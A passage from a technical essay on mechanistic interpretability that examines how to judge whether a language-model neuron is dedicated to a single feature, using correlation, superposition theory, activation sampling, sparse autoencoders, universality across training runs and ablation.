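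Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network with squared activations whose task is to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and have mean zero and variance 1. The solution depends on their kurtosis, k = E[x⁴], which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. For k above 3,

- a feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ > T,
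- it gets nothing if vᵢ < 2T/(k − 1),
- it gets part of a dimension if vᵢ is in between.

The threshold T is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Suppose each feature is nonzero on a share p of inputs, and its nonzero values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero. Its kurtosis is then 9/(5p), or 36 at p = 0.05, so features share dimensions if their importance is between about 0.06T and T. At p = 0.6 the kurtosis is 3 and this range disappears, so features at least this common either get a full dimension or are left out.

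A feature always gets a full dimension if it is important enough. With N features and D neurons, where all but one of the features are equally important, the remaining feature gets its own dimension at any level of sparsity if it is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others. For 512 features and 64 neurons, this threshold is about 8 times.

A feature with a capacity of 1 has a full dimension to itself, but it may still be spread over many neurons, because rotating the layer leaves every capacity unchanged. A single neuron may also carry two features that each have a capacity of ½. Scherlis and colleagues find large ranges of sparsity and importance where the toy models of Elhage and colleagues give a feature about half a dimension, probably because it is paired with another feature that points in the opposite direction. They point out that, with the right rotation,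 such a pair becomes one neuron that holds two features and overlaps with nothing else.

They also prove that any layer that uses all its capacity consists, after a suitable rotation, of separate blocks. Features in different blocks do not overlap, and each block is a tight frame, like the pentagon in the previous section. So if linear neurons line up with the blocks, and the features are independent with equal variance, no two neurons are correlated, whether a block contains a single feature, an opposite pair or hundreds of overlapping features.

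### Shared features that correlation misses

As the previous section showed, two neurons can share a feature and still be uncorrelated if some features exclude one another. Suppose neuron A fires for feature 1 and neuron B fires for feature 2. Each feature is present on 1% of inputs, but they never occur together, perhaps because they are different words and each input is one token. Both neurons also fire for feature 3, a rarer word present on 0.01% of inputs.

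If each neuron is either on or off, the correlation between A and B is about −0.0002. Features 1 and 2 exclude each other, which makes A and B fire together less often, but feature 3 almost exactly offsets this. If features 1 and 2 were independent, the correlation would be about 0.01.

The two effects cancel exactly when the shared feature's rate equals the product of the two neurons' firing rates. A hidden feature can therefore account for a share of A's firings equal to B's firing rate, which is 1% in this example but would be 10% if B fired on a tenth of inputs. More sensitive measures of dependence, such as mutual information and distance correlation, would also be zero, because two neurons that are only on or off are independent if they are uncorrelated. To find the shared feature, we have to look at the inputs on which both neurons fire. A million inputs would contain about 100 of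 them, all showing the same word.

Two neurons can also split a single feature. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features that can be positive or negative. Without superposition, the solution uses two neurons for each feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both neurons carry only that feature, but they never fire together. If the feature is nonzero on 5% of inputs and its values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between the neurons is only −0.02. An analyst could easily conclude that each neuron is the only one that carries its feature, which would be correct only if the positive and negative values count as separate features.

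### Networks with the same loss and different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found networks that performed equally well but had very different neurons. Good performance therefore doesn't by itself show that each feature has its own neuron.

Their networks start with 512 features. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so about eight are present at a time, and each present feature takes a value between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear output layer, then has to recover all 512 features from those numbers. The ReLU layer has twice as many neurons as there are features, but the features already overlap in its 64 inputs.

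To score a neuron, they present each feature alone at full strength and divide the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations:

r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ))

Here Fⱼ is an input that contains only feature j, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5, and they call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. The formula ignores negative activations, so a neuron that responds positively to one feature and negatively to another would also score 1. ReLU activations are never negative, but gated neurons' activations can be, so anyone who applies the score to gated neurons should score the two signs separately.

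Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. If features were assigned to neurons at random, only about 310 of the 512 would have a neuron to themselves, so training separated the features far more thoroughly than chance would. This fits the commenter's prediction, since features often occur together in this data. But the networks with low learning rates were trained on the same data, so co-occurrence does not guarantee separation.

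The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing when other features activate it weakly. Jermyn and colleagues therefore lowered all the starting biases by 1 to steer training towards monosemantic neurons. At first no neuron fired, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the networks could start learning, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with comparable loss.

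The method has limits. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss when there were 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, and slightly lower loss when there were more than 512 neurons. Monosemantic neurons became rarer once about 16 features were present at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of inputs to the layer. On a second task, which required absolute values, a negative starting bias was not always enough, and the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

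A negative bias also shrinks correlations, for the reasons given in the section on thresholds. In a network like this one, low correlation and monosemanticity could therefore occur together because the bias causes both, even though neither implies the other.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept some very polysemantic neurons. The layer had exactly 65 of them when it had 64 inputs, 33 when it had 32 and 130 when it had 128. Together they compute an almost linear function that adds a small amount to each feature's output, in proportion to the feature's value. The number of inputs limits how many independent directions such a function can have, which explains why there are about as many of these neurons as inputs. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why there are slightly more neurons than inputs.

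These leftover neurons could easily look uncorrelated with the monosemantic ones in a pairwise test. If a linear neuron weights all 512 features equally, apart from sign, its correlation with a neuron dedicated to any one of them is only about 0.04 in magnitude, even though the 512 dedicated neurons together explain all of its variance (R² = 1).

The five features with two neurons show the reverse case, where each neuron carries one feature but the neurons are clearly correlated. Weak signals are usually interference from other features, so the best output is close to zero for a weak signal and close to the signal itself for a strong one. One ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once. The second neuron adds another bend, which brings the output closer to this ideal. In the networks that Jermyn and colleagues examined, the bends came at feature values of about 0.4 and 0.8. Neurons with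 those thresholds correlate at 0.77 if interference is ignored. Both neurons are monosemantic, but neither is dedicated, because they carry the same feature.

### Features that occur together

Dedicated neurons can be correlated if their features tend to occur together. A neuron that detects only whether a passage contains the word "Christmas" will correlate with one that detects only whether it contains "December", because the two words often appear in the same passages.

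Elhage and colleagues studied an extreme version, with pairs of features that are always present or absent together but take independent values between 0 and 1 when present. If the features are present on 5% of inputs, two neurons that copy one feature each have a correlation of 0.74. If the two features never occur together but each is still present on 5% of inputs, the correlation is only −0.04. An analyst who looks for uncorrelated neurons would therefore reject dedicated neurons for features that always occur together and keep those for features that never do.

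When features are correlated, neurons must mix them to be uncorrelated with each other. If features a and b have equal variance, a neuron that computes a + b and another that computes a − b are uncorrelated, however strongly a and b are correlated, while two neurons that compute a and b separately are as correlated as the features themselves. In this case, a training penalty on correlation, like the one Yan and colleagues used, would favour the mixed neurons over the dedicated ones.

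In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together get orthogonal directions if the network has enough space. If it doesn't, they get directions close to each other, so that each reinforces the other. With even less space, the network represents only their main shared component, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference between them. Features that exclude each other tend to get opposite directions, which makes them natural candidates for sharing a neuron.

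In one experiment, a network with two hidden dimensions was trained on three pairs of correlated features. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged into one direction. Correlations in the data therefore influence which features are grouped. If the groupings were random, a neuron that combined two features in one network would usually have no counterpart in another, so comparing the networks would expose it. But two networks trained on the same data may well group the same features.

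Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied more realistic correlations by training autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. With few hidden dimensions, or with a penalty on large weights, the representations of words on similar subjects clustered together, and those of the months formed a circle. This overlap helped the autoencoders reconstruct the lists, since the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly argues that overlap between features in language models may encode how their meanings are related, and need not be a side effect of packing in too many features.

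Prieto and colleagues also trained a ReLU autoencoder on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, and with 6 to 10 it placed them in opposite pairs. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, orthogonal to the others, and the circle no longer appeared in the weights, although the features were still correlated. If each of those directions were a neuron, the neurons would be dedicated and would have the same correlations as the features.

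Shi and colleagues caution that the placement depends on the training objective and the full distribution of the features, not only on correlation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) examines the objective of a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input with only a few active units. In one example, an autoencoder with three units, two of them active at a time, had to represent four independent concepts. It began with nearly one concept per unit, but training made the units mix concepts because this reduced the reconstruction error.

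A simple calculation shows why co-occurrence encourages merging. Suppose one linear unit represents two on/off features with orthogonal directions, which occur together with probability q and each occur alone with probability s. If the unit represents only the first feature, it loses the second whenever that is present, and the average squared error is q + s. If it represents their sum, it reconstructs both perfectly when they occur together and has a squared error of ½ when only one is present, so the average is s. Merging therefore reduces the error by q, the probability that the features occur together. This result applies to a single unit that only reconstructs its input, whereas a hidden neuron in a language model also has to support the computations of later layers.

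Merging two features, a and b, into one neuron can leave it with no correlated partner, because the feature that would have driven a second neuron now drives the first. Whether the merged neuron carries one feature or two depends on how the network uses them. If a and b always occur together with the same value, nothing in the data distinguishes them, and it makes sense to treat them as one feature. If each sometimes occurs alone, inputs that contain only one of them will show that the neuron responds to both.

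## Checking what the neuron responds to over its whole range

To check whether a neuron represents more than one feature, analysts usually read only the 20 or so inputs that activate it most. A second feature that activates the neuron less strongly won't appear among them. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens fires 200,000 times in a sample of 20 million, so the top 20 are only 0.01% of its firings.

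Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations also makes it seem more selective than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the neurons of Gemma 3 4B with the units of a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input using many rarely active units. They scored how easily one can tell a unit's activating examples from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder units on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range.

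### Sampling and clustering

The analyst starts by recording the neuron's activations on a large body of text, keeping positive and negative ones apart. The next step is to divide the range into bands, from the cutoff for "on" up to the maximum, and draw the same number of examples from each, say 50. Most firings are weak, so the analyst also needs to note what share of them each band holds. Here is an invented example:

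| Band | Share of firings | Average activation | Share of examples that fit the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 10 | 98% |
| Middle | 25% | 3 | 80% |
| Weak | 70% | 1 | 30% |

The description fits 98% of this neuron's firings in the strong band, but 46% of all its firings. Weighting each firing by its activation gives 67%, which better reflects the neuron's influence, because the next weight matrix multiplies the neuron's output vector by its activation.

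Clustering the examples then shows whether they fall into separate groups. One method clusters the texts by meaning, using another model's embeddings. Tigges and colleagues instead cluster by computational role, tracing which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons it affects. They call the resulting groups "modes". The two methods can disagree. Clustering by meaning would separate the password cracker and Gospel author contexts of the "John" neuron described above, even though the neuron promotes "John" in both.

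A clustering algorithm will usually divide any set of examples into groups, so finding clusters is weak evidence that the neuron represents several features. Applying the same procedure to random directions in the layer shows how many clusters to expect from an arbitrary mixture of features.

### Describing and scoring

The analyst, or a language model, writes a description from half of the examples and keeps the rest to score it. It helps to look at the text on both sides of the token and at the words the neuron promotes. Cammarata found that a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions only because the tool used the preceding text. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of the "John" neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't include the word "John".

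A description needs two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the description, so it measures whether the neuron fires only for this feature. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron fires. The claim that the neuron carries one feature depends mainly on precision. Low recall means that the description is too broad or that the neuron misses part of the feature, which other neurons may carry.

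Published tests often combine the two. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from its top contexts, then used the description to classify 20 new examples. The neuron was active on ten of these, sampled in proportion to activation strength, and inactive on the other ten. The average score was 0.866 for neurons in a model built to have sparse activations, 43% higher than in an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

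A description can get a high score of this kind even when its recall is very low. Suppose an analyst describes the earlier Lisbon neuron, which fires on 0.1% of inputs, as a neuron for place names, which make up 10% of inputs. All ten active examples fit the description, and so does about one of the ten inactive ones, so the description scores about 95%. Yet the neuron fires on only 1% of place names. To measure recall, the analyst has to collect inputs that fit the description, including place names other than Lisbon, and count how many activate the neuron.

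The opposite failure, also common, is that a neuron responds reliably to one thing but more strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. For 1,500 phrases, neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the probability that a random example with the phrase scores higher than a random one without it.) But when they checked the text that activated each chosen neuron most, it was almost never the phrase. For transcoder units, it was the phrase 75.6% of the time.

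### How often neurons in current models pass

The most detailed results come from Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, who studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal importance. Neurons with multiple modes had only a few, though some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages its model's predictions, and replacing it with the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

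These results mostly concern strong activations. To justify that focus, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. As the Lisbon example shows, random text is also an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the description. The 95% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions name something the neurons respond to, but weaker evidence that they cover everything the neurons respond to.

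In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, judged about nine in ten poles to be single-purpose, though these often had minor side uses close to the main one. About 7% did two related things, and Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged on strong activations. According to the essay, such figures depend on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing.

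These numbers are far higher than those from 2023. According to Cammarata, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the rise from 1.7% to 90%, but the two figures also come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

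inneratom-ai tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. The study covered 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without experts), and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even in the model Goodfire tested, the share kept is about 18%, not 7.8%, after counting the "shared expert" that runs on every token.

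This affects how much of the range a description has to cover. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is among those kept on 21.5% of tokens. A description based on its strongest 1% of activations would cover less than a twentieth of the activations the model needs. But the study measured only sparsity. It doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a labelling study.

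*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for expecting superposition in the residual stream (the running state that layers read from and add to) but not in the hidden neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which is probably not worth correcting. VPD, a method that breaks the hidden layers into subcomponents, also finds fewer active subcomponents than neurons. The argument applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity.

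If Linsefors is right, one common explanation for polysemantic neurons doesn't apply to these layers. Each neuron could still represent several features, because features can share neurons without superposition. Researchers also haven't settled the question. Turner, Wu and Batson still start from the standard view that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026).

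### What the base rate does to the inference

Suppose we know what share of a layer's neurons carry one feature. Let L be the probability that a single-feature neuron is uncorrelated, divided by the probability that a neuron with several features is. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an uncorrelated neuron carries one feature = L × odds for neurons in general

When features are assigned to neurons at random, as in the previous section, every neuron is uncorrelated and L is 1. If 90% of neurons carry one feature, inferring "one feature" from zero correlation is right 90% of the time, but only because of that base rate. If only 1.7% of neurons carry one feature, the same inference is wrong 98.3% of the time.

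In a trained network, L could be above or below 1. It was below 1 in the model of Lecomte and colleagues, because the shared neurons were less correlated than the dedicated ones. Strongly negative biases can push L above 1 by making neurons both more selective and less correlated. But even L = 2 would raise 90% only to 95%, and 1.7% to 3.3%.

Testing which inputs the neuron responds to can provide much stronger evidence. If 90% of single-feature neurons pass a test and only 10% of other neurons do, the likelihood ratio L is 9, and a pass raises the probability that the neuron represents a single feature from a base rate of 50% to 90%.

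The base rate should come from the same layer as the neuron being judged, and it should count neurons rather than poles. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al.) studied seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had "seemingly dedicated" neurons for features of the wider context. Cammarata's figure is that 90% of poles have one main job. If a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, both have one main job in 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may still be different.

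### What counts as one feature

Many words have several unrelated meanings, which can make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about money and rivers might represent two concepts, or it might just detect the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two possibilities by comparing neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They used 407 words with several senses and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

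In all nine models, activations were more similar when inputs shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Among neurons classed as polysemantic by standard scores, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. That figure comes from a dataset of ambiguous words, so the rate in ordinary text may differ.

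Correcting for the effect changes fewer classifications than one might expect from the 57%. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa could reclassify only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons as word detectors, which they consider a conservative lower bound. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem, since 18–36% of their active units blended different senses of a word.

Ait Hou and Hwa give only weak evidence for their claim that the networks don't simply inherit this effect from the input embeddings. They take the extra similarity from sharing a word rather than a meaning, and divide it by the difference in similarity between sharing both and sharing neither. By their own criterion, this ratio should be higher in the hidden layers than in the embeddings, but it is 0.71 to 0.88 in the embeddings and falls from 0.74 to 0.29 in GPT-2's hidden layers. Many of the neurons may therefore just be responding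 to the token's identity.

The same design can test a single neuron. A neuron that detects the word "bank" should fire for both senses of the word but not for "lender" or "riverside". A neuron that represents both concepts should also fire for the synonyms.

Other neurons respond to things that are related but not the same. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could count as one feature or three. Training checkpoints, if available, can at least show whether the responses developed from one another.

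A broad enough description will cover any two clusters, so the analyst can use recall to reject descriptions that are too broad. "Names and software" covers both Johns, but the "John" neuron presumably doesn't fire on most names or most software, so recall would be low. "Places where 'John' is a likely next word" also covers both and should have much higher recall.

### Different features at different strengths

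A neuron might also respond weakly to one feature and strongly to another. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) grouped activations by the category of the input text, such as sport or business. Within each category, a unit's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and for the most important units these curves overlapped little. In one unit of a Llama model, the science and technology stories that produced typical activations for that category were about computer chips. Stories with activations near the upper end of the range also included business themes, and those near the lower end included sport and world news.

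Haider and colleagues then tried to erase one category from a model's predictions by changing activations only within that category's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories than disabling the whole unit, or up to 14 points less in Llama. The ranges therefore carry some usable information about the category.

These units are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not hidden neurons taken after a nonlinearity, and the categories are very broad. We would also expect a bell curve from a unit that adds up many small contributions. So the results don't show that hidden neurons represent distinct features in separate bands, but they are a good reason to describe each band separately before writing one description for all of them.

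Separate bands can mean different things only if later layers treat a large activation as more than a scaled-up small one. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that language models can do this, using a single vector trained to steer a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt optimized the vector for this purpose, so the result shows what is possible rather than what neurons normally do.

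Some weak activations extend the theme of the strong ones. According to Cammarata, the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If the examples shift gradually from the Titanic to ships in general as activation falls, it is reasonable to call that one graded feature. If the examples in a lower activation range include an unrelated cluster, the neuron carries a second feature.

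### What a finite test can miss

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Some of these cells respond to different pictures of one celebrity but to none of 100 other pictures. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many untested things such a cell would respond to.

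Let a be the share of all the objects a person knows that activate a given cell. Suppose the cell responds to s out of S pictures, and that every value of a was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives a the probability density

(S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. The mean of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, the mean is about 2%, or roughly 390 objects for someone who knows 20,000.

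One cell provides little information about a, and assuming that all values of a are equally likely pushes the estimate up. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled 1,425 units from 34 recording sessions with 11 patients, who saw about 88 pictures per session. Their best estimate of a was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a looser definition of a response. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them at 0.54%.

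A simpler calculation shows why one object per cell is implausible. If each cell responded to exactly one of 20,000 objects, only about 6 of the 1,425 units would have responded to any of the pictures. In fact, about 270 did, and they responded to at least two pictures each on average.

The estimate depends on the pictures being a fair sample of what the patients knew. Most showed celebrities, landmarks and family members, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things, so Waydo and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. The cells might also represent only a few hundred currently relevant things, and each cell could then respond to just one or a few. The model predicted about 16 responsive units per session, but the recordings had about 8, so the cells seem to vary more than the model allows.

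Waydo and colleagues found that the cells were highly selective, with no significant correlations between them. But each cell probably responded to dozens of things that nobody had shown the patient.

With a language model, the analyst can test far more inputs, but a sample can still miss a feature. If a second feature causes a share q of a neuron's firings, n randomly chosen firings will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If it causes 10% of the firings, a sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time. If it causes 1%, it takes a sample of about 300 to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron that fires mostly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes, and a small sample could easily miss the tornadoes.

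More examples don't help if the text never contains the feature. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. The analyst can search for inputs instead of sampling them. Tigges and colleagues had agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents worked from the neurons' descriptions, but the analyst could also ask an agent to find text that activates a neuron and doesn't fit its description.

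### Whether the neuron reappears in other networks

Comparing separately trained networks can expose features that share a neuron by accident, but not groupings that come from the training data. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring neurons by running five separately trained copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and finding each neuron's most correlated counterpart in each of the other copies. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

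Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium and 4.16% of those in GPT2-small met this standard. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as a neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma. They typically had large negative biases and fired rarely but sometimes very strongly, as one would expect if each represented a single feature. Other neurons' inputs to the nonlinearity were usually close to normally distributed, as a sum of many small contributions would be.

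A match in another network is therefore moderate evidence that a neuron represents a single feature. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence against it. If most neurons mainly represent one feature, most single-feature neurons in these models would have no match, perhaps because different networks divide the same material differently.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of neurons classed as universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. The share depends heavily on the correlation threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6, so a neuron's correlation with its counterpart is more informative than the label "universal".

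### Whether a sparse autoencoder gives the neuron its own unit

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder has one output weight for each neuron. We can use these weights to check both parts of "dedicated". If no other neuron carries the feature, the feature's unit should have its weights concentrated on this neuron. If the neuron carries no other feature, no other unit should have a large weight on it.

An early replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, measured how concentrated each autoencoder feature's weights were across the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. For 3.9% of features, a single neuron accounted for more than 35% of the squared weight and the next nine for less than 10%. Another 4.0% were concentrated on a handful of neurons. The remaining 92.1% were spread widely, with less than 35% of the squared weight on the top ten neurons.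 According to the replication, noise in the autoencoder might make some features look less concentrated than they are.

These percentages describe autoencoder units, not neurons. The analysis left out about 60% of the 16,384 units because they almost never fired. The 3.9% is therefore about 250 units, which can match at most one neuron in eight. The analysis also didn't check whether other units had large weights on the same neurons, so even those neurons may not have been dedicated to a single unit.

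Later work gives neurons a larger role. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for "neuron features", units whose input and output weights both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these made up 5.9% of units in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. They fired much more often than other units and accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all unit activations. Part of the contrast with the earlier 4% therefore comes from counting activations instead of units.

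Neuron features are also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. At a width of 256,000 units, about 20,400 units had a close match in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Most units that were not neuron features had no close match, so a transcoder spreading a feature over many neurons is weak evidence unless a second transcoder does the same.

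A matching unit doesn't show that the neuron carries only one feature. Neuron features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, so most of a neuron's firings occurred when its matching unit was inactive. Those firings might be weaker responses to the same feature or responses to something else. The analyst has to sample them to find out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. Transcoder units that combined two to four neurons did isolate "red".

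A transcoder's initialization affects how many of its units match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the units' input weights close to those of neurons instead of at random, the share of units whose input weights resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. An analyst who uses a match as evidence should therefore check that it also appears with random initialization.

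## Checking what the neuron does to the output, and whether other neurons can replace it

Correlation measures whether neurons are active on the same inputs, not what their activity does. One neuron can replace another only if it is active on the same inputs and has a similar effect on the rest of the network. Suppose one neuron promotes "an" as the next word before names of fruits, and another promotes it before job titles. They have the same effect but are never active together, so neither can replace the other. Two neurons with a correlation of 1 can't replace each other either if they promote different words.

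A replacement may also have no noticeable effect until the original neuron is switched off. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so switching one off leaves the layer's other activations unchanged. Any neuron that reacts to the loss must be in a later layer, where correlations within the original layer can't reveal it. Such a reaction can make the original neuron look unimportant, but it doesn't mean that the neuron shares its feature with a neighbour, because "dedicated" concerns only the neuron's own layer.

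To test a neuron's effect, an analyst can read its output vector, switch it off on inputs with and without the feature, compare the damage with that from switching off similar neurons, and try to recover the feature from the rest of the layer.

### The neuron's output vector

A layer's output is the sum Σ hᵢvᵢ, where hᵢ is neuron i's activation and vᵢ is its column of the next weight matrix. Each neuron therefore contributes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, which can be negative. In a language model, the inner product of vᵢ with a word's output weights shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that word's score. The words identified this way are a less reliable guide to the effect of neurons far from the output, because later layers process what those neurons add.

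Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which takes later layers into account. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages the model's derivatives over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate average to each cluster of activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

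Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

That figure is compatible with neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs, because such a neuron could still add a single concept each time it fires. A gated neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative would also pass, because it never adds both at once. The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons.

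The earlier "John" neuron shows that unrelated inputs can have the same effect on the output through one neuron, since it promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −v. An analyst who read v would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

Later layers receive the same vector in both cases, so this neuron alone doesn't indicate which John the text is about. Any ReLU neuron has a fixed output vector, even one that fires for cats and cars, so having one doesn't make a neuron monosemantic. A better check is to switch the neuron off in each context and see which words become less likely. If "John" becomes less likely in both, the neuron has one role, but if the words differ, the network is using the same vector for two purposes.

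Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an analyst can look for possible replacements by comparing the target neuron's output vector with those of neurons in later layers.

### Switching the neuron off

The analyst needs two sets of inputs on which the neuron fires, one with the proposed feature and one without it. Inputs on which a ReLU neuron doesn't fire are no use, because its activation is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. A random sample of text without the feature might consist almost entirely of such inputs, and the neuron would then seem to have no other function.

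Average loss over ordinary text is a poor measure of the effect of switching off a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens and switching it off raises the loss on each of them by 0.5 nats, the right word becomes about 39% less likely on those tokens, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. The loss on words that depend on the feature, such as "Portugal" after a mention of Lisbon, is a better measure.

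Early experiments on image classifiers ran into this problem. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured how selective each unit was for one class of image and how much the loss rose when the researchers removed it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. This correlation came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly found that removing class-selective units from a trained ResNet-50 hurt accuracy less than removing random ones.

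These results show that selectivity does not predict a unit's overall importance, but a unit may still matter for the class it is selective for. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing selective units lowered accuracy on some classes, though not always the class the unit was selective for. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

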